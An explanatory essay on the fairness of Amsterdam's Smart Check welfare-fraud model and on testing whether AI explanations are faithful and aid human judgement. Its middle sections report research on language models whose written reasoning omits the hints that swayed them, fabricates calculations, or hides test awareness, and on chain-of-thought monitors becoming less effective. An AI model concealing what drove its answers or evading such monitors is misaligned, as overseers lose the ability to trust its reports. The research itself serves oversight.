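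This equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, an American score for predicting re-arrest. ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Chouldechova shows that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score whose high-risk ratings are right equally often for each group must have unequal false positive or false negative rates.

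The equation doesn't prevent a developer from reducing bias on several definitions at once. Imagine a better model that wrongly flags 40 people and misses 40 in each group of 1,000, with the same base rates as before. The gap in false positive share falls from 4 points to zero, the gap in false positive rates from 18 to about 2, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6 to about 2. The gaps in flag rates and missed cases also shrink. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result, as people often do, when it writes that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". A trade-off becomes likely when a developer shifts mistakes from one group to another without making fewer of them.

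A system that meets one standard of fairness can also meet others, contrary to the Pulitzer Center story's claim that it "will inevitably violate others". For example, a model can have equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates across groups with different base rates, provided that it misses a larger share of cases in one group. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it misses.

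### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share. Its officials reasoned that investigating people who have done nothing wrong harms them, and that this burden should fall equally on all groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was too narrow a measure, covering how efficiently the model predicts but not its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

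The choice matches one path through the handbook's decision tree, which comes from the University of Chicago. The developer first decides whether fairness concerns who gets selected or who suffers from errors. If it concerns errors, the developer then decides whether the labels, meaning the recorded right answers, can be trusted, and whether the intervention punishes or assists people. For a subsidy, missed cases do the most harm, and for a fraud investigation, false alarms do. Finally, the developer chooses whose risk to compare: everyone in each group (the false positive share), only those under investigation (the false discovery rate), or only those who did nothing wrong (the false positive rate).

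The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs to know only the size of each group and what investigators found among the people flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people who were not investigated had their applications in order.

But the city's measure, the false positive share, equals FPR × (1 − *p*), so two groups with equal shares but different base rates must have different false positive rates unless nobody is wrongly flagged. The city's officials may not have wanted this. If the first model had wrongly flagged 137 per 1,000 applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her application would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. She could reasonably object that her risk of a needless investigation should not depend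 on how many other non-Dutch applicants make mistakes.

The question about labels is harder for the city to answer. It admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. All the measures in the table except the flag rate assume that the labels are right. In the decision tree, a developer who doesn't trust the labels has to abandon error-based measures and try to work out how a sensitive characteristic causes the decision.

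These measures also don't settle whether a model breaks the law. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, notes that lawyers and data scientists often don't know how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A report that a model "passed the bias test" should therefore name the measure, the groups compared and the size of the gap that counted as a pass.

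### Labels and proxies

The first model's bias had at least two possible sources, the labels it learned from and the inputs it used.

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had decided whom to investigate and what counted as a serious error. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that this could build old biases into the model. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more fraud among its members.

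The selection of cases may also have introduced a bias in the opposite direction. When the city tested its own caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people and men. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, each needless investigation would add a record of a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong to the training data, and the model would learn that applicants with similar entries are low-risk. The caseworkers' bias against Dutch applicants would then lead to a model biased against non-Dutch applicants. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the numbers, and it means that knowing the training data were biased is not enough to infer the direction of a model's bias.

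The training data also contained few ordinary applicants. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged about 7% in practice. The model learned to distinguish between people who had already aroused suspicion, but the city used it on all applicants.

Proxies are inputs that look neutral but are linked to a sensitive characteristic. The handbook gives the example of a British school whose admissions model rarely selects foreign applicants. The administrator removes nationality from the inputs, but the results stay the same because postcode is closely related to nationality. Amsterdam left out postcodes for this reason. But the number of addresses on file might also differ between groups, for example if recent migrants move more often because they can't find permanent housing.

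With an explainable boosting machine, a developer can measure how much each proxy contributes to the gap between two groups' average scores. The model adds up contributions to get a score, which it then converts into a probability. The gap in average scores is therefore the sum of the gaps in average contributions. If the number of addresses adds 0.30 to the average non-Dutch applicant's score and 0.10 to the average Dutch applicant's, that input accounts for 0.20 of the gap. The developer can repeat this calculation for all 15 inputs to see which contribute most. With a more opaque model, the developer would have to rely on attributions from a post-hoc method.

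The calculation explains the gap in scores but doesn't show whether the gap is justified. The developer still has to check whether the input predicts real errors equally well in both groups. For example, a record of four addresses might be associated with undeclared income among Dutch applicants but only with insecure housing among migrants. Both the calculation and this check require data on nationality, even though the model doesn't use it. For organisations without such data, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* proposes a method of looking for bias that doesn't require information on demographic groups.

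### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city's team found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team tried to correct only the nationality bias, using reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training.

The team gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that had needed investigating, and did the reverse among cases that had not. A common version of the technique picks the weights so that the labels no longer depend on the group. The Dutch and non-Dutch base rates above, 47% and 59.7%, average 53.35%. Each non-Dutch case that needed investigating would therefore count as 53.35/59.7, or 0.89 of a case, and each Dutch one as 53.35/47, or 1.14. Cases that didn't need it would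 count as 1.16 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.88 for Dutch applicants. In the weighted data, 53.35% of each group needs investigating.

Reweighting trains the model as if the groups had the same base rate, without correcting any labels. This is sensible if the recorded difference came from biased investigations, but if the difference was real, the model learns from false base rates.

The correction worked by the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people had grown substantially. The first model's flags had already been right more often for non-Dutch applicants. If a model flags fewer non-Dutch applicants and drops the weaker cases first, its remaining flags for them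 will be right even more often.

The correction also affected full-time parents, a group the team had not considered. Those who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and the difference was larger after reweighting. Such side effects are likely because Smart Check has no input for nationality. Reweighting can only change the curves for inputs such as assets and addresses, and the new curves apply to everyone, so a correction meant for one group can also raise a parent's score.

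Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised the related objection that a model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The results that the city later shared with Lighthouse Reports covered gender, age, citizenship and parenthood one at a time, so they could not show whether this had happened. Testing combinations takes many more cases, because dividing people by gender, citizenship and parenthood alone makes eight groups.

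### A pilot in which the bias reversed

The city then tried the reweighted model on real applications, but sources give different dates for this pilot. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August 2023, and a later account on the City of Amsterdam's research platform gives April to August. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, and according to the Pulitzer Center story, officials had set a March start. The register's dates and the March date probably reflect plans. The city's later account is the best guide to the whole period, and June to August may be when the model checked all incoming applications.

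The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, the reverse of the first model's bias. The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted it to fall, and each investigation was barely more likely to find something than before.

The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Suppose half the training cases needed investigating but only 7% of real applicants did, and the two populations were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Correcting for the lower base rate multiplies the odds by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.096. The model would then flag people with as little as a roughly 9% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports also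 concludes that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal is harder to explain. The team chose the weights using past investigations, in which non-Dutch applicants had the higher base rate. If that difference was smaller or absent among ordinary applicants, the correction would have gone too far. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would be about 17%. That three-point gap would be 1.7 times its standard error, and statisticians usually want a ratio of about two before they rule out chance.

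This may be why the official evaluation sounds so different. The City of Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". Both accounts of bias can be reasonable, because a small sample can contain a gap without proving that it would persist. But they can't both be right about false positives, because if investigations rose and the share that found something stayed the same, more people were investigated needlessly.

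Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence, since it published its data and code, while the city's summary contains no figures. But privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. In running the tests, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change in results was due to the model and how much to different people applying.

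### Whether to build the model at all

Some critics objected to the project before it had produced any results. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate". It also argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued. De Zwart thought that no technical adjustment could justify judging people by data about others' past behaviour. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, said that what counts as bias is a political question, and she complained that the council had heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

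These objections would apply even to a model with equal error rates. A measure of bias compares the burdens on different groups, so the gap can be zero even when every group's burden is too heavy, as it would be if the city wrongly investigated 30% of each group.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model.

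Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it also meant going back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. This is a fair criticism of the alderman's standard, since caseworkers could not have met it either. It is a weaker argument for keeping Smart Check, because in the pilot the system had increased investigations without clearly finding more errors per investigation. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

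## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Amsterdam's developers could read the reasons for a score directly from their model's curves. An opaque model needs a post-hoc explanation, which can be plausible, meaning it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful to the model.

In the worked example, the bank refused the loan applicant mainly because of her debt ratio. An employee who hasn't looked at the calculation might tell her in a letter that her income was too low, which is plausible because her income is below average. The bank can check this explanation by replacing her figures with average ones, one at a time, and running the model again. With an average income, her estimated chance of repaying rises from 47.5% to 57%, still below the 60% the bank requires. With an average debt ratio, it rises to 69%, and she gets the loan. Her debt ratio therefore lowered the estimate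 more than her income did, but the letter doesn't mention it.

### Changing the inputs that supposedly mattered

To judge a method of explanation and not just one letter, a tester repeats the bank's check on many cases:

1. Get the explanation for each case and rank the inputs by how much they supposedly mattered.
2. Replace the top-ranked input with a neutral value, such as the average, and record the new output.
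3. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Start again with the inputs in random order, for comparison.

If the ranking is faithful, changing the features in ranked order should move the output much faster than changing them in random order. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on lending data in 2020, and it distinguished between two versions of Shapley values that had both looked reasonable.

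The test can mislead when two reasons are each enough to produce the decision. If a bank refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40% or a missed payment, and an applicant has both, replacing either one alone does not change the decision. A tester who never replaced both together would conclude that neither mattered. The test can also mislead with images, because blanking out part of a scan can produce a picture unlike any in the training data. The output may then change because the picture is strange, regardless of what the blanked part contained.

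### Scrambling the model

A saliency map is a visual explanation that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They made maps for a set of pictures using trained image classifiers. Then they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made new maps after each step. By the end nothing the networks had learned was left, so if the original maps explained the trained networks, the final maps should have looked very different.

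Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however much of it they scrambled. The maps that failed this test also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. The researchers also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what the digit looked like.

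Two more methods multiply a pixel's influence by its brightness or colour value, so the picture itself shows through in the map. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team had scrambled many layers. But the map's signs, which mark whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original ones. Anyone checking the maps by eye could miss that change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged these findings by showing that the outcome depends on the task. The researchers built pictures containing several objects and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided BackProp highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for an untrained network, so it passed the test. A method can therefore fail because of the pictures used. Passing is also weak evidence that a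 map is accurate, because a map can change with the model and still describe it wrongly.

A hospital can still use the test on its own scans. If the supplier's heat map outlines the tumour both for the trained detector and for a scrambled copy, the map shows doctors where the tumour is but not how the detector found it.

### Repeating the explanation with slightly different inputs

The tester can also change a case by an amount too small to matter, confirm that the output stays the same, and compare the explanations. If they differ widely, the explanation a person receives depends partly on chance. As Adebayo and colleagues note, two teams had shown by 2018 that an attacker can manipulate explanations, so a reassuring one may result from tampering.

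An explanation that changes sharply between similar applicants can still be correct, because the model's score may change sharply too. Suppose the bank's model subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of anyone with a high debt ratio and an income below 35,000. Two applicants with the same high ratio, one earning 34,900 and the other 35,100, would get quite different explanations, and both could be correct, but their scores would also differ. An explanation is suspect when it changes a great deal while the score stays the same.

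### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, but an explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the answer depends partly on the text the model has already written. But other things may affect the answer too, and the written reasoning may leave them out.

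To test a model's written reasoning, researchers add a hint to the question, since they can't replace a paragraph of text with an average value as they can a number. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they infer that the hint changed the answer and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

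In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen ran this experiment with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the team found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the switched answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account is no more reliable than a short one. Models that had learned to exploit the hints through reward training mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

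Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases where the hint was in words, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor guide to this rate, as two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

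Young used two systems to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The main one, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
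|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Results for the professor hint depend heavily on the judge. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did not find that the reasoning relied on his opinion, even though the model being tested had switched to his answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judging rule were used.

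Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Their explanations are therefore more useful for detecting misconduct than for showing a customer whether an assistant agreed with her only because she had said she was an expert.

She may also see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a cruder keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a company that shows customers the answer and hides the trace is showing them the text that is less likely to mention what influenced the model.

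### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

A trace can leave out the hint and still be accurate about the rest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can be faithful, based on experiments with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Similarly, a person might give her real reasons for choosing a restaurant without mentioning the advertisement that made her think of it.

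Whether that defence works depends on what the hint does to the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether the hint makes the reasoning plainly illogical, biases it slightly at many points, or acts only near the beginning or the end. To tell these apart, the researchers had the model write its reasoning again from different points and measured how sentences encouraged by the hint shifted the final answers. If a few early sentences account for the shift, a reader can at least examine them, but a slight bias throughout the text is much harder to spot.

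Some of the missing information is available before the model writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning matched the accuracy of a language model that had read the whole trace in predicting whether the model would use the hint. Probes applied after the reasoning did better. The defence therefore rebuts the charge that the trace is fabricated, but a reader who wants to know what decided the answer still needs evidence from outside the trace.

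### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. They compared the model's description of how it got the answer with the method they traced inside it.

A single unit in such a network usually does several unrelated jobs, which makes the network hard to interpret, so the team trained a substitute for parts of it. The substitute was made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. The team traced how these features influenced one another on the way to the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other dealt only with last digits, and contained a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95.

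When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But it had used the same features as before. The team's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process that didn't require it to describe anything.

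The school method correctly gives 95, so this explanation would satisfy almost anyone, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who carries digits might forget the 1 and write 85. The traced method would presumably fail when the rough estimate is too far off, and checking how the model carries digits would not reveal that.

A traced path is still a hypothesis, because the substitute only approximates the real network. The researchers tested such paths by altering features in the original model. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The bank's check works the same way, but it changes an input instead of a step inside the model.

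Tracing can also expose reasoning that a model has made up. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the square root of 0.64. Tracing showed the same intermediate step that appeared in the written reasoning. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but tracing showed no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the other two findings, because the method captures only a fraction of what happens in the network and could have missed it.

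Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Understanding one circuit took a few hours of human work, even when the prompt was only tens of words long, so an auditor could not have used this method to explain a day's loan decisions.

### What interpretability research can supply now

Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, although translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic's team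 now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a model's internal activity using two other language models. One describes a snapshot of that activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt snapshot close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without this appearing in its output.

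The descriptions are also explanations, so they need testing too. Their training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and a description could contain a plausible but false sentence without making the second model's reconstruction of the snapshot any less accurate. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also released trained versions for popular open models, which outside auditors can use. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so it isn't available to customers who can reach a closed model only through its provider's service.

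Other tools read out individual concepts from a model's middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses, but caution that the result is preliminary. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) produce a readout for each word of the written reasoning and train a classifier on these readouts to detect where the reasoning stops being faithful.

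According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on text-translation tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, an investigator can use them to find leads but not to confirm that a particular explanation is true.

### The case for reading imperfect traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring a model's written reasoning alongside other methods, though they accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour. This requires less than faithfulness, because the written reasoning can omit much of what the model did and still reveal that it is planning something harmful.

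A rough calculation suggests that reasoning traces are much more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. Suppose an improper influence affects 10 answers in 100, it is visible in the reasoning in 75% of those cases, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the other answers. An alarm is correct about 89% of the time, and a trace that raises no alarm lowers the chance of an improper influence from 10% to 2.7%. If the influence is visible only 25% of the time, an alarm is still correct about 74% of the time, but a trace that raises no alarm lowers the chance only to 7.8%.

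The hint experiments may also understate how useful traces are for difficult tasks. A model can adopt a professor's answer without any reasoning, but it may need to write down the steps of a complicated plan to carry it out. However, newer models depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

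OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The researchers measured how well models perform without this reasoning and how far they can control what they write in it. Better initial training on text and some changes in network design improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over it. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective.

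Korbak and colleagues are right that developers should read the traces while they remain informative. A developer who relies on them has to measure how much they reveal in every new model. A trace that is good enough to trigger an investigation may still be a poor answer to a customer who asks why her claim failed.

### A fluent rationale offered as an account of the system

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to assess claims and promises an explanation with every refusal. After each refusal, its software prompts the model for a reason, such as a missing receipt, and sends the reply to the customer. The insurer then tells its regulator that the system is explainable. It has shown that the model can write a clear, specific reason, but not that the missing receipt led to the refusal. If the model decides such claims automatically in the EU, the explanation may also fall short of the Dun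 & Bradstreet judgment, because the customer is entitled to an account of the procedure "actually applied".

The insurer can test the stated reasons without seeing inside the model. It selects a few hundred refused claims and alters each one so that the stated reason no longer applies, for example by adding a missing receipt. It then runs both versions several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. If most of the refusals stand, either the claims had other defects serious enough for refusal, which the explanations should have mentioned, or the stated reasons did not cause the refusals.

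Then the insurer changes something the explanations never mention, such as the customer's surname or a colleague's note that the claim looks suspicious. If refusals turn into payments more often than when it reruns the unchanged claims, the explanations omit something that affects the decisions. A regulator can ask for both sets of results, and well-written sample explanations don't meet that request.

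## Testing whether explanations lead people to trust correctly

A faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately describes the model, can still make decisions worse. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasons given for it look sensible. Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires an experiment with the people who will read them.

### Whether explanations produce trust

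Explaining a system doesn't always make people trust it more, and more trust isn't always good, although developers often assume both. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first assumption the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis. It quotes a dozen papers that make some version of the assumption and cites experiments that contradict it, including one in which too much information reduced trust. An explanation can fail to raise trust because the person already trusts the system completely, can't understand the explanation, or learns from it that the system has a fault. In the last case, the explanation has worked and the fall in trust is a good result.

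Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means the two share about 4% of their variation. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation doesn't show whether people trusted the systems that deserved it.

More trust isn't always an improvement. In the experiment reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who trusted the system more were more likely to correct their own mistakes when its advice was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when its advice was wrong. Trust had no significant correlation with accuracy when participants had initially disagreed with the system.

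### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. To test for it, a researcher collects cases with known answers and pairs some with correct advice and others with incorrect advice. She randomly assigns participants to see the advice with or without explanations, then counts how often each group follows the correct advice and the incorrect advice.

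Suppose staff at a company decide whether 100 invoices are genuine, and software advises them correctly on 80.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct final answers | 76 | 80 |

Rejecting wrong advice in a yes-or-no task gives the right answer, so staff got 76 invoices right without explanations (64 + 12) and 80 with them (76 + 4). The company could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 80%, but staff also accepted twice as many wrong recommendations, 16 instead of 8. They could have got 80 right by following every recommendation without looking at an invoice.

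The gain in accuracy depends on how good the software is. With explanations, staff follow 95% of right advice and reject 20% of wrong advice, compared with 80% and 60% without them. If *a* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, explanations improve accuracy only when

0.95*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*) > 0.80*a* + 0.60(1 − *a*)

which means when *a* is above about 73%. If staff behaved the same way with software that was right 70% of the time, explanations would lower their accuracy from 74% to 72.5%.

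The company also has to compare the harm from each kind of mistake. With the explanations, staff rejected right advice 12 fewer times but accepted wrong advice eight more times. If accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the explanations leave the company worse off, despite the higher accuracy.

### What people thought before they saw the advice

These counts don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A clerk who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them asked participants for their own answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

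- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists each classified 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The doctors switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the advice was right, and they kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the advice was wrong. They therefore corrected 139 mistakes and made 82 new ones, which fits the study's reported improvement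 in accuracy of about 1%. If they had adopted the advice every time they disagreed with it, they would have corrected 1,384 mistakes and made 569. These doctors needed to rely on the system more, even if that led to some extra errors.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may change how they behave. Researchers use this step, called cognitive forcing, to reduce overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that helped. If staff will see the advice straight away at work, a test that requires an answer first may understate how often they accept incorrect advice.

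### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations would protect patients from a biased model, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

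The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They diagnosed two patients without AI to set a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six other cases came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. The explanations were images, and those for the biased model showed it using features irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the bias.

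McKnight's Senior Living gives the changes from the baseline, from which the accuracies follow:

| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Clinicians did 11.3 points worse with the biased model than with no AI. The explanations recovered about 2.3 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did not help most of the clinicians spot the wrong advice, but unlike in the invoice example, they did not make it more persuasive.

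The researchers suggested several reasons. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the clinicians didn't know that a model could be systematically biased. The clinicians may also have needed more practice with the explanations, and text might have worked better than images. They were judging written cases and could not examine a patient or order another test, so they might have caught more errors on a ward.

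### Explanations in words

Language models have since made text explanations easy to produce, and experiments show that people find these explanations persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table is the average of the share of right answers people followed and the share of wrong answers they rejected.

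| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Only participants who saw sources followed right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers looked plausible, and people would probably follow wrong answers less often on easier questions. The sources were real and relevant, which a language model's sources often aren't.

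Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct in 75% of cases. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Participants' accuracy rose, but there was no sign that they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

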